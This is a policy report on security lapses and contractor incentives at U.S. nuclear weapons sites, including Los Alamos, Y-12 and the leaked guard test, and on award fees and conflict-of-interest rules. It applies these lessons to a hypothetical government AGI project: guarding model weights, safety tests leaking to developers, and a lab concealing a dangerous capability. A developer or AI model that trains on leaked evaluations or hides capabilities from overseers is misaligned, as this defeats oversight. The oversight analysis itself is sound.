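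Office work and other low-risk activities resumed by mid-August, but the last hazardous work did not return to normal until May 2005. The shutdown had some value, since review teams found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, over 400 of which needed attention before work could restart. The laboratory also reduced its classified disks and drives from more than 80,000 in late 2003 to about 20,000, and moved them into 20 staffed libraries. Having fewer portable copies probably improved security more than another round of training would have.

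Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) compares the laboratory's estimate of $121 million with NNSA's upper limit of $370 million and considers neither accurate. The two methods treated partly reopened units differently. For example, if a unit spent $10,000 a day on labor and resumed the 40 percent of its work that was low-risk, the laboratory then counted $6,000 a day as shutdown costs, while NNSA kept counting the full $10,000 until the whole unit reopened. NNSA also included far more of the laboratory's overhead.

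Two weeks into the shutdown, NNSA had told the laboratory to track the costs, but the laboratory estimated them with a formula instead of recording how employees spent their time. When NNSA later asked for the actual hours, the laboratory replied that reconstructing them back to October would take more than 16,000 staff hours and cost $1.6 million, and NNSA did not insist.

The government paid nearly all of the cost of the shutdown. NNSA questioned only $14.3 million, which GAO thought reasonable because the contract allowed shutdowns for serious safety and security problems and federal officials had taken part in the main decisions. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*, committee chairman Joe Barton said taxpayers should not have to pay for the university's ineptitude. His complaint is understandable, but contractors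 would be slower to order shutdowns if they had to pay for them.

NNSA paid the university $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee for the year and called this the largest fee reduction in the history of the national laboratories (NNSA 2005). The $5.8 million reduction was less than 5 percent of the laboratory's own estimate of the cost.

### Classified pages in a trailer

On October 17, 2006, police in Los Alamos searched a trailer while investigating one of its residents for drugs. They found a flash drive with images of classified documents, and hundreds of printed pages with classified markings. Another resident, a 22-year-old woman, had taken them home from her job with a laboratory subcontractor, where she scanned old weapons records for an electronic archive. She said she had wanted to catch up on her work, and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, according to Campus Safety's *Nuclear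 Laboratory Fined $3 Million for Lab Breach*.

Seven years after Richardson's order, the worker's vault-type room contained classified computers with open ports. The laboratory had bought locking racks after an earlier incident, but at some point decided that computers inside vaults did not need them. Laboratory officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that locking the racks could have prevented the download. The worker also had access to a classified printer that her job did not require, and the room was too noisy for colleagues to hear it.

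Computer staff had discussed the danger that spring in emails copied to NNSA's site office. One wrote that it would be "a simple matter to plug some recording device" into an open port and copy files. The laboratory had covered some ports with tamper-evident tape and disabled others with software, but it had never adopted one solution for the whole site. In many units, the security officer who approved security measures also ran the computers. A survey that had reached about 80 percent of the laboratory's organizations found that 62 percent of security officers could be supervising their own work.

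In fiscal 2005 and 2006 the federal site office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the laboratory's classified systems. They approved security plans on paper and had no time to visit the rooms. A separate oversight office in the Energy Department was supposed to inspect the systems in detail every two years, but it had not done so for about four, partly because of the 2004 shutdown and partly because inspections paused while the laboratory changed contractors. The government's responses to earlier failures had therefore delayed the inspection most likely to find the open ports.

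The change of contractor also made it harder to assign blame. On June 1, 2006, Los Alamos National Security, LLC, a company formed by the University of California, Bechtel and two other firms, took over the laboratory. The new company listed cybersecurity as an inherited problem it could not afford to fix quickly, because the university had not implemented most of NNSA's cybersecurity guidance. During the inspector general's inquiry, a laboratory official said there was too little money to implement most of it. In September 2006, the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned that a planned 30 percent cut in cybersecurity funding would make things worse.

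The worker admitted printing documents on July 27, 2006, eight weeks after the handover, according to SC Media's *Energy Department hits university with fine over Los Alamos breach*. The department still proposed fining the university $3 million, the largest fine it had ever assessed, and the new company only $300,000. Diverse: Issues in Higher Education reported the university's argument that it no longer ran the laboratory and that a subcontractor's employee had committed the breach. The department replied that the university had left behind "structural management deficiencies". It had a good case, since the ports had been open for years. In December 2007 the university accepted responsibility and settled for $2.8 million, according to NNSA (2007). The new company, which the university partly owned, had already paid its fine.

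In January 2007, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced that he had asked Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, to resign because the agency had not corrected its security problems. Brooks had not personally left the ports open or the racks unlocked, but he led the agency responsible for checking such decisions. His dismissal is a rare case of a federal supervisor facing visible consequences for a failure at a contractor's site.

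### Y-12 on July 28, 2012

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012, and NNSA officials considered it one of their most innovative and best-performing sites. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists walked through the woods to its Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, the main American store of weapons-grade uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) gives the most detailed early account of what followed.

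The activists cut through the outermost fence around the building, and alarms went off. The fixed camera that should have shown guards that area had been broken for about six months. Another security feature, which the inspectors did not identify publicly, had also failed. It would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they passed the outer fence. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because routine tests checked only that it was sending a signal.

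An officer stationed inside the building, close to the hole in the fence, broke NNSA's rules by checking the alarm with a movable camera. The camera showed the intruders, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the nearby window or gun port.

The three cut two more fences and reached the building, where they painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the outer wall. Officers who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance workers, who they said often arrived at night without warning. NNSA questioned that explanation, and a site office told the inspectors that night work required approval. The inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts.

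The guard force was slow to send anyone. When an officer drove over, he stayed in his vehicle to answer a supervisor's phone call, and he told inspectors he had not noticed the activists until they walked up and "surrendered." He did not draw his weapon, and he let them move around and take things out of their backpacks. No one secured the scene until a supervisor arrived. Guards then locked down the protected area and searched for other intruders.

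The activists never entered the building or touched any uranium. The building's heavy construction was part of the site's defense, and one official cited it to justify NNSA's decision not to install an extra barrier outside. Other officials said NNSA had dropped the barrier to save money. The barrier could have delayed or even stopped the activists. Without it, attackers with explosives would have had that much more time at the wall.

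### Why known faults lasted

Two companies protected Y-12 under separate contracts with NNSA. B&W Y-12, which operated the site, maintained the cameras, fences and alarms. WSI-Oak Ridge supplied and trained the guards. The guards depended on equipment they did not control, and they often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

While B&W Y-12 was installing an $85 million security upgrade, WSI-Oak Ridge raised many concerns and recommended delaying parts of it. A group of staff from both companies agreed that several of the problems mattered for security. B&W Y-12's project manager classed many of them as enhancements for another team to handle later, and after the break-in he could not tell inspectors exactly how many had been fixed. The upgrade also took maintenance workers away from repairs, so the backlog of broken equipment grew.

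The company allowed repairs to wait. Y-12 classified cameras as "security significant," one step below "critical," although the Pantex Plant classified them as critical. The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. A senior Y-12 contractor official told inspectors that even critical repairs could take five to ten days, and later conceded that this timeframe was a goal rather than a requirement.

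Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither group assessed the combined effect of the faults, such as when a camera and a detection feature failed along the same stretch of fence. Federal officials at the site told inspectors that under the contractor assurance system, they could no longer make the contractor do repairs if it had identified the problem and put a substitute in place. The usual substitute was to send a guard to check each alarm, but on July 28 nobody did this promptly.

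The same system gave headquarters a favorable picture of security. NNSA's site office based its quarterly security reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. An independent review in May 2012 also concluded that Y-12 would probably detect an intruder, but it covered only the alarm system, which did go off during the later intrusion.

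Federal officials shared responsibility more directly. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less security money, citing new technology and a smaller site. WSI-Oak Ridge stopped its nightly patrols inside buildings, reduced its roving patrols and planned to cut 70 jobs. NNSA expected the new equipment to reduce the need for guards, but the site was using guards to compensate for broken equipment.

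### The leaked guard test

A month after the break-in, the Energy Department's Office of Health, Safety and Security began a full inspection of the guard force. Late on August 29, an inspector riding in a patrol vehicle found a written test, with the answers, that guards were due to take the next day. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the test got into the vehicle.

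The inspection office had emailed the test to B&W Y-12 and NNSA's field office so they could check its accuracy. The email was encrypted, and only approved "trusted agents" were supposed to receive it. B&W Y-12 forwarded it to a manager at WSI-Oak Ridge who was not a trusted agent, and he passed it to other officers. One of those officers discussed the questions at a daily meeting and sent them to shift captains as study material. Captains and lieutenants then gave them to the guards.

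WSI-Oak Ridge's staff said they had not meant to cheat and had not noticed the heading that identified the document as a test. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but did not find their account credible. The officer who first sent out the questions had warned in his email that guards should not have them in hand "during an audit." The company's formal response later included a copy of the email without that phrase. The officer said he had printed the wrong version by mistake, and the company fired him.

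The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the test, but said it was not his role to comment on it. Inspectors explained that federal staff at many sites knew too little about guard work to review such a test, so contractors helped check the questions for their own exams. NNSA blamed a contractor official's misuse of the trusted-agent arrangement and denied that its supervision had contributed. NNSA's account explains the leak at Y-12, but not why the contractor had the test. In a 2004 inquiry into Y-12, the inspector general had already heard of improper conduct on guard-force tests in Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

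### Who paid for Y-12

NNSA moved the guards under B&W Y-12's contract, so that one company was responsible for the guards and the equipment. After the test leak, B&W Y-12 ended WSI-Oak Ridge's subcontract and employed the guards directly. NNSA also asked B&W Y-12 to explain why it should keep its contract, and later cut the company's fee. A different contractor took over the site in 2014.

The first officer to reach the activists lost his job within two weeks. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by POGO, an advocacy group that investigates government waste and misconduct, argues that he was the one guard who did his job, since he apprehended the intruders. The inspector general's account of his conduct is much less favorable. But he had not broken the camera or canceled the patrols, and disciplining him fixed neither problem.

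The activists received the heaviest punishment. In 2013, a jury convicted them of sabotage and damaging government property, and they spent about two years in prison before an appeals court threw out the sabotage convictions.

Y-12 spent more than $50 million on security upgrades but did not produce the integrated system NNSA had required, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, which summarizes the inspector general's 2015 audit.

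### False alarms and federal failures

The guards' slow response was partly understandable, because alarms at Y-12 often went off for no good reason. A senior NNSA official thought that the false alarms and the long reliance on substitutes for broken equipment might have made the guards complacent. One of the site's first steps after the break-in was to reduce false alarms.

It is also unclear how much of the blame belongs to the contractor model, because government-run offices have lost sensitive data in similar ways. A hacker took a file with the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 federal and contractor employees from NNSA's own service center in Albuquerque. Officials did not properly notify the people affected until about ten months after detecting the theft. In a July 2006 report, the inspector general blamed poor communication and confusion over who was in charge. Brooks received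 a reprimand over the case months before he lost his job.

The Central Intelligence Agency had a worse loss in 2016, when one of its software engineers stole a large collection of hacking tools and gave it to WikiLeaks. The agency's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that removable storage devices were not effectively controlled. The CIA did not realize what it had lost until WikiLeaks began publishing the material a year later. The case closely resembles Los Alamos in 2006, except that the people responsible were federal employees.

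Recent intrusions haven't been limited to contractors either. In July 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into Energy Department systems, including some at NNSA. The department described the impact as minimal, and press reports said there was no known loss of classified information.

Federal employment therefore doesn't prevent careless security. The more specific problem at the contractor-run sites was that federal officials who knew about a fault believed that fixing it, or even asking for a repair, was someone else's job.

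### Guarding model weights

An inventory would reveal a missing hard drive, but not that someone had copied model weights. In 2006, Los Alamos learned of the copying only because police happened to be looking for drugs. An AGI project would need a record of every transfer out of its systems, and the people who run those systems should not be able to change it. The Los Alamos survey suggests that this separation is easy to neglect.

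A model's size offers some protection that weapons data lacks. A small part of a model's weights is usually of little use to a thief, whereas part of a weapon design may be valuable. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Someone with an open port could copy that to a pocket-sized drive, but sending it over the network would take more than eleven days if the data center's outbound connections could carry only one megabyte a second in total. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

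Fences, patrols and heavy walls protect uranium because a thief has to carry it away, and guards may catch the thief on the way out. These defenses would matter less for model weights, which can be stolen over a network, though a data center would still need them against sabotage and intruders who wanted to plug in a device. A fast response would also achieve less after a theft, because recovering one copy of the weights does not remove any others.

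The management failures at Y-12 would carry over to an AGI project with little change. A cloud company might maintain the servers while an AI lab ran the models and a security firm watched for intruders, and the security firm could be the last to learn that a monitoring tool was down. Automated alerts are also often false, as they were at Y-12. The contract could make one organization responsible for the whole system and require it to report faults to everyone who depended on the equipment. After the break-in, NNSA officials thought Y-12 should have followed Pantex, where substitutes for broken equipment needed federal approval. An AGI contract could require the same approval and have each temporary fix expire after a few days unless a federal official renewed it.

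The leaked test has a parallel in AI development. A developer that receives a safety test early can train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the result will show little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Federal evaluators would need to write at least some tests themselves and keep control of them.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. Like a weapon design, an important improvement to an algorithm may fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory, so limits on data transfer would not stop someone from taking it. To protect these secrets, an AGI project would have to depend on who had access and whether colleagues felt able to report a mistake, which were the weak points at Los Alamos in 2000.

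## Award fees and penalties

The government repays an operating contractor's costs, so when something goes wrong the contractor usually risks little except its fee. NNSA grades each contractor once a year and uses the grade to decide how much of the available fee to pay. Officials can cut the payment further after a serious safety or security failure, and the Energy Department can impose fines.

### From plan to payment

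The cycle starts with a performance evaluation and measurement plan, which sets out what NNSA wants from the contractor in the coming year. The plan divides the work into goals and attaches part of the fee to each. Federal staff collect evidence during the year. At Y-12, they give the contractor feedback twice a year, according to NNSA's *FY 2025 Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. They use inspections and audits, but also the contractor's self-assessments and assurance system, so some of the evidence comes from the company NNSA is grading.

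After the year ends, NNSA's evaluation report rates performance on each goal. NNSA's *FY2023 LANL PEMP TRIAD*, a plan for Los Alamos, has officials judge the objectives under a goal together, so a strong result on one can make up for a failure on another.

A fee-determining official then sets the amount. For fiscal 2024, headquarters made the decision on Los Alamos and informed the field office manager that Triad, the laboratory's operator, had earned a rating of Excellent and 91 percent (Robbins, 2024, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*). The contractor cannot negotiate the result, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.401 General* (2026) leaves both the decision and the method to the government alone. The contractor also cannot earn back a lost fee the following year.

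### What each rating pays

The regulation sets five ratings and limits the share of the award fee that each can pay:

| Rating | Share of the award fee | What the contractor did |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | Exceeded almost all of the significant criteria |
| Very Good | 76–90% | Exceeded many of them |
| Good | 51–75% | Exceeded some of them |
| Satisfactory | No more than 50% | Met the contract's overall requirements |
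| Unsatisfactory | Nothing | Failed to meet the overall requirements |

A 2009 rule in the Federal Register tied ratings to percentages of the award fee. GAO had found a few years earlier that the Pentagon was paying billions of dollars in award fees regardless of results. Under the current percentage bands, a contractor that does only what the contract requires should receive at most half of the available award fee.

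The rewritten acquisition rules keep the same bands. *FAR Part 16 crosswalk*, a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows the same table under a new section number. The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-21 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 16* (2026) put the new text into effect at the department that January.

The push for fixed prices could affect award fees more. In *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026) tell agencies to also justify, by July 2027, existing contracts that don't have fixed prices and have at least 18 months left. The exemption for research and development still applies. A fixed-price contract can include an award fee without special approval if the fee depends only on factors other than cost. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price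 Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that agencies will use more such contracts.

The Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the national laboratories, gives letter grades instead, up to an A+ (4.3). The grade for scientific work sets the share of the fee a laboratory earns, and the grade for management and operations, including safety and security, can reduce that share but not increase it. On the scale these laboratories have long used, an A in science earns 97 percent of the fee, a B+ earns 91 percent and a C earns 50 percent. A B+ means the laboratory met expectations, so the Office of Science pays 91 percent for roughly the performance that earns at most 50 percent under the wording of the federal table.

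Operators of these laboratories can also earn extra years on their contracts through good grades. An older list in the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* shows that the operator of Lawrence Berkeley had earned 14 of 15 possible extra years and the operator of Fermilab 10 of 15. An extra year is probably worth more to an operator than a few points of fee, because it brings another year's fee and postpones competition for the contract.

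### What Triad lost in 2025

For fiscal 2025, NNSA put about $28.5 million of Triad's fee at risk. The amounts and ratings below come from NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), and the last column shows each amount multiplied by the share Triad did not earn.

| Goal | Fee at risk | Rating and share earned | Fee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | Very Good, 90% | $1.00 million |
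| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | Excellent, 93% | $0.20 million |
| Science and technology | $2.85 million | Excellent, 98% | $0.06 million |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.27 million | Very Good, 85% | $0.64 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | Good, 75% | $1.07 million |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | Excellent, 93% | $0.30 million |

Triad earned 89 percent overall and lost about $3.3 million. Construction received the lowest rating. NNSA found cost and schedule overruns on many high-priority projects, "a lack of urgency" in several cases, and poor concrete in the walls of a new building. Those problems cost Triad about $1.1 million. The government bore most of the cost overruns because it reimburses Triad's costs.

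Triad received 93 percent of the fee for leadership, a rating that is harder to reconcile with the text that accompanies it. Triad was late in telling the local federal staff about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and unplanned releases that it had to report to the state of New Mexico. NNSA also found that Triad's assurance system still did not consistently provide reliable management information. A field office depends on its contractor for this kind of information.

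### Cuts for safety and security failures

Contractors can lose more of their fee after NNSA has rated their performance. A standard clause in M&O contracts, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), lets the contracting officer reduce the earned fee when a contractor breaks safety, environmental or secrecy requirements. The size of the cut depends on how serious the failure is.

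| Degree | Cut in the earned fee | Safety example | Secrecy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26–100% | A violation that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker | A violation that puts Top Secret information at risk |
| Second | 11–26% | A breakdown of the safety management system | A violation that puts Secret information at risk |
| Third | Up to 11% | Failure to tell the department about an event the contract requires it to report | A violation that puts Confidential information at risk |

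The percentages have barely changed since 2011. They apply to each failure, but the total cut cannot exceed the fee the contractor earned for the period. If the contractor has already received too much, it must pay back the difference. The government can also cut the fee if it learns of a failure after the year ends.

Before deciding, the contracting officer must consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the contractor had over the event and whether it found the problem itself. These can bring the cut below the usual range. Failing to report the loss of classified information promptly is a separate failure, so a contractor has a financial reason to come forward. But a contractor that thinks nobody will discover a loss can still do better by not reporting it.

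The rating and the clause are separate, as a case at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina shows. A worker was severely injured there in August 2025, and the accident led to a federal Accident Investigation Board, which makes it a first-degree failure under the clause. In NNSA's *Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), the goal that covers safety still earned 85 percent, partly because NNSA approved of how the company's leaders responded. Any serious financial penalty for the injury would have to come from the clause.

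The clause would need rewriting for an AGI project. Its security provisions depend on classification, so they would not require a fee cut if a foreign government stole unclassified model weights. Its safety provisions mainly protect workers and the environment, and they list significant harm to the public only among third-degree failures. An AGI contract could define its own first-degree failures, such as starting a large training run without approval or concealing a dangerous capability from the field office.

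### Fines and the nonprofit exemption

The Energy Department can also fine contractors for breaking its rules on nuclear safety, worker safety and classified information. Congress authorized the nuclear safety fines in 1988 by amending the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government covers its nuclear contractors' liability for accidents. Congress set the maximum fine at $100,000 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled it.

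The 1988 law exempted several laboratory operators by name, including the University of California and the University of Chicago. The department gave other nonprofit educational institutions similar relief. The usual argument was that universities earned little from running laboratories and might leave if the work put their own money at risk. Because of the exemption, inspectors could find serious violations at Los Alamos and calculate a fine that the University of California never had to pay.

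In 2005, Congress replaced the exemption from nuclear safety fines with a cap. Under contracts signed since then, a nonprofit operator's fines cannot exceed the fees it receives under the contract in the same year. Congress had put a similar cap on security fines for the exempted operators in 1999. A nonprofit can lose its whole fee through fee cuts and these fines combined, but it does not have to draw on its endowment.

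The department can both fine a contractor and cut its fee for the same violation, unless the violation is of the department's worker safety rules. Fines have generally been small compared with the value of the contracts, including the $3 million fine the department proposed against the University of California over the 2006 breach.

Few of these fines would apply to AGI work. The nuclear safety rules don't cover a dangerous training run. The fines for mishandling classified information could apply to an AGI contractor working for the Energy Department, but not to one working for the Commerce Department. The cap on fines for nonprofits would not protect a for-profit lab, but Congress would first have to create a fine for breaking AI safety rules.

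### When the cuts were large

NNSA cut the Y-12 operator's fee for fiscal 2012 by about $12 million after the break-in there.

The largest cut followed an accident on February 14, 2014, when a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in a salt formation in New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed nitrate salts with an organic, wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral absorbent, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed. The release exposed more than 20 workers to low levels of radiation. The repository did not accept waste again for about three years.

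NNSA paid Los Alamos National Security, the company that ran the laboratory at the time, about $6 million of a possible $63 million for fiscal 2014. It also refused the company an extra contract year and took back one the company had already earned. The lost fee of about $57 million was nearly ten times what the University of California had lost after the 2004 shutdown, but only a little over a tenth of the department's early estimate of roughly half a billion dollars for recovering and upgrading the repository.

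Officials can evidently impose severe penalties, but both cuts followed failures that had already become national news. Before then, the camera at Y-12 had been broken for months and crews at Los Alamos had packed many drums with the same litter, yet neither contractor had lost a comparable amount of its fee. Cuts of this size punish a contractor after a disaster but give it less reason to fix a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

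### How often contractors earn nearly everything

In most years the ratings are high and close together. ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports that contractors at six of NNSA's eight sites received Excellent ratings and 91 or 92 percent of the fee. The contractors at Los Alamos and Savannah River each earned 89 percent for running the site. Triad earned 91 percent for fiscal 2024.

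Cleanup contractors can earn an even larger share of their available fees. N3B, which works at Los Alamos, earned $15.8 million of a possible $16.7 million in fiscal 2025, or 95 percent, according to ExchangeMonitor's *N3B picks up 95% of fee for fiscal 25* (2026). According to a 2023 review, the company's employees were reluctant to record problems.

Scores varied by only three percentage points across eight very different sites, which suggests that officials make little use of the scale. On Triad's fee, that difference would be worth less than $1 million. The high scores may still partly reflect good work, since the contractors are experienced, know the goals in advance, and can correct problems after the midyear feedback.

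Officials graded one project at the site far more harshly, a plant to make plutonium cores for warheads. The site's operator, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, is also designing and building this plant, for a separate fee. According to NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2026), the company received a Satisfactory rating and 39 percent of the fee that depends on officials' judgment. It also received 40 percent of the fee that depends on set milestones, or about $13 million of a possible $32 million, according to ExchangeMonitor.

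The company therefore lost about $19 million on the milestones alone, nearly six times what Triad lost across all its goals. In a general evaluation, good work elsewhere can hide a failing project. An AGI agency could likewise set a separate fee for security or for the quality of safety cases, so that a more capable model could not make up for failures in either.

### Whether fees improve management

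Supporters think award fees focus managers on what the government wants. An operating contractor spends public money and has no customers to lose from month to month, so the yearly goals give its executives a reason to put the agency's priorities first. At Los Alamos, one goal for 2025 was to run the plutonium facility around the clock four days a week. Triad did that and then began moving to seven days. It might well have done so without the fee, because NNSA and Congress were pressing for more plutonium cores.

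Critics reply that fees reward what officials can measure within twelve months. It is hard to grade an experiment in a single year if it takes eight years or usefully proves an idea wrong. The National Research Council found that the weapons laboratories' contracts typically tied 10 percent or less of the performance fee to the quality of science and engineering. Science and technology still made up only a tenth of Triad's at-risk fee in 2025.

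The evidence that fees have damaged research is weak. Current and former staff told the council's committee that larger fees had influenced managers' decisions or would do so, but when the committee asked dozens of scientists and engineers for specific cases, it received none. It still warned that science could suffer if the fees grew too high or the criteria discouraged experiments. Senior NNSA managers told the committee that the award fee did not strongly motivate the laboratories. If that is right, the fee probably does little harm to science, but it also can't do much to discipline managers.

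Contractors' reporting is a greater concern. NNSA judged progress on the plutonium plant from data that Savannah River Nuclear Solutions supplied. The company's reports showed the project as "green" even as it fell behind, and NNSA called the company "negligent in reporting project slips and challenges." Nothing proves that the fee was the motive, but a contractor whose pay depends on its own figures has a reason to present them favorably. Internal auditors had the same incentive when their bonuses depended on that fee.

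Critics also blame fees for damaging relations between the government and its contractors. Contractors have a reason to dispute faults that lose them money, while officials who must defend a grade are encouraged to record more of them. The National Research Council found the relationship between NNSA and its laboratories "becoming dysfunctional." But it found many of the same problems at Sandia, where the fee had stayed at about $25 million since 1993, as at Los Alamos and Livermore, where fees had risen sharply. Distrust and detailed federal control probably mattered more than the size of the fee. Some later reviewers still wanted to abolish award fees.

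### A worked example

GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* describes a ten-year, $25 billion contract, which averages $2.5 billion a year. Suppose a laboratory spends that much annually and its available fee is 1 percent of spending, or $25 million, all of which depends on the rating. If NNSA rates the contractor Very Good and awards 80 percent of the fee, the contractor earns $20 million and loses $5 million.

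Officials then discover that the contractor let someone copy Secret files, a second-degree failure, and they find no mitigating factors. The clause requires a cut of 11 to 26 percent of the earned fee, or $2.2 million to $5.2 million, which leaves the contractor with $14.8 million to $17.8 million. In total, it has lost $7.2 million to $10.2 million of the available fee, which is at most about 0.4 percent of the laboratory's spending.

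The contractor could also lose the remaining $20 million for a first-degree failure. The most it could lose in fees for the year is therefore $25 million, and the government would still reimburse the contractor's allowable costs.

### Whether a fee could discipline a frontier lab

For a company created to run one laboratory, a $25 million fee is most or all of its annual profit. The same fee would hardly matter to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. If investors value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, the entire fee is one part in 70,000 of its value, equivalent to $10 for a household with $700,000.

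An AGI project would probably have a much larger budget than Los Alamos. If it spent $300 billion a year, the sum Harris and Harris cite for cloud infrastructure in 2025, a 1 percent fee would be $3 billion. Losing the entire fee would cost Anthropic less than 0.2 percent of its market value.

Comparing one year's fee with a company's whole value is a little unfair, because the value reflects many years of expected profit. If investors expected a $3 billion fee every year forever and discounted it at 5 percent, the fees would be worth $60 billion, or about 3.4 percent of the company, which is enough for a board to care about. But a fee cut affects only one year's payment, and the company would lose the later fees only if it lost the contract.

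The company would also compare the penalty with what it could gain by breaking a rule. If skipping a safety test let Anthropic release a product sooner and raised its value by 0.01 percent, or $175 million, its shareholders would come out ahead even if the government took the whole $25 million fee. A full year of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine, $1 million a day, would come to only about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's value.

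A small fee doesn't always lead to poor behavior. Honeywell, which runs Sandia and the Kansas City plant, earns billions of dollars a year from its other businesses, yet it earned 92 percent of the available fee at both sites in 2025. It presumably cares about its reputation with a major customer. It also has little to gain commercially from cutting corners on warhead parts, which it can't sell to anyone else. A frontier lab, by contrast, might be able to sell much of what it learned on a government project.

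A published rating might influence a listed company more than the fee. If a rating of Unsatisfactory lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion. NNSA publishes its evaluations with some passages removed, and an AGI agency could do the same. A highly classified project might have to keep its ratings secret, though, in which case investors couldn't react to them.

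The contract could also put more money at risk. Under Harris and Harris's plan, the government could hold back, say, 5 percent of the investors' profits for several years and keep the money if a serious failure were discovered. On profits of $100 billion, that would be $5 billion, or 200 times the fee in the example. Holding the money for years would also suit AI, because a hidden flaw or a stolen copy might not be discovered until long after the yearly evaluation.

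## Conflicts between the public project and the contractor's own business

A contractor that loses part of its fee may still profit overall if government work helps its other businesses. Federal rules therefore limit how contractors may use the knowledge and influence they gain from a contract. The legal term for this problem is an organizational conflict of interest, because the competing interest belongs to the company as well as to individual employees.

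### Three kinds of conflict

In December 2022, Congress ordered clearer definitions of these conflicts. The FAR Council proposed them in January 2025 and distinguished three kinds:

- **Unequal access to information:** the government has given a contractor information that other bidders lack and that could help it win a contract.
- **Biased ground rules:** a contractor's work under one contract lets it influence the requirements or selection criteria for another.
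- **Impaired objectivity:** a contractor has a financial or other reason to give the government advice that isn't impartial.

A company that knows the work better from having done it before has only a "natural advantage," which the council does not consider unfair by itself.

The proposal is still not in force. Congress set a deadline of June 2024, and in July 2026 four senators from both parties wrote to ask when the council would finish (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, contracting officers use older rules with a similar scope. The Energy Department and NNSA apply a version that keeps the conflict rules with plain-language edits, according to the Department of Energy's *Class Deviation Findings and Determination Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Part 9* (2025).

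The codified version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* explains its conflict-of-interest rules through examples. A company paid to define how a rocket fuel must perform can't have the supply contract if the agency will use that definition to choose a supplier. A contractor that helps a regulator process license applications should not advise the applicants. But a company that develops new equipment may write the specifications and then sell the equipment, because the rules treat a developer's head start as unavoidable. The rules are much stricter for advisers than for builders, and a frontier lab running an AGI project would mostly be a builder. The agency head, or a senior official with delegated authority, can also waive any of these rules in writing.

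### What operating contracts add

Management and operating (M&O) contracts must include a conflict-of-interest clause suited to the work. The Department of Energy's *970.0905 Organizational and consultant conflicts of interest* also requires the contracting officer to make sure that the clause restrains dealings between the people who run the site and their parent company. The restraints must cover site access, transfers of technical information and any other advantages the parent might get from the contract.

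The Department of Energy's *Part 909-Contractor Qualifications* (2026) contains the model clause on these conflicts, last revised in May 2026. A contractor may not use unpublished government information for private purposes without written approval. It also may not advise the government about products it helped develop or market, unless the contracting officer directs it to in writing. These limits also apply to the contractor's parent company and other affiliates. If the contractor breaks them or hides a conflict, the department can end the contract and bar the company from related work.

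Two exceptions would matter greatly to a frontier lab. The contractor may still sell the government its standard commercial products, which for a lab would include access to its models. It may also use for its own purposes the technical data it first produces under the contract, subject to the contract's terms on patents, data rights and security. Much of what a lab learned from a government training run could fall under this second exception.

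The rule against FFRDCs using their special access to compete with private firms has become stricter. The codified text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, says such competition is "not the Government's intent," while the FAR Council's rewritten *Part 35* (2025) says FFRDCs "must not" do it. Both versions let an industrial company operate a center as a separate unit. The ban on competing for federal contracts doesn't cover the parent company's other work, so a lab could put its AGI project in a new division and keep bidding against its rivals for other federal AI contracts.

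### The Sandia lobbying case

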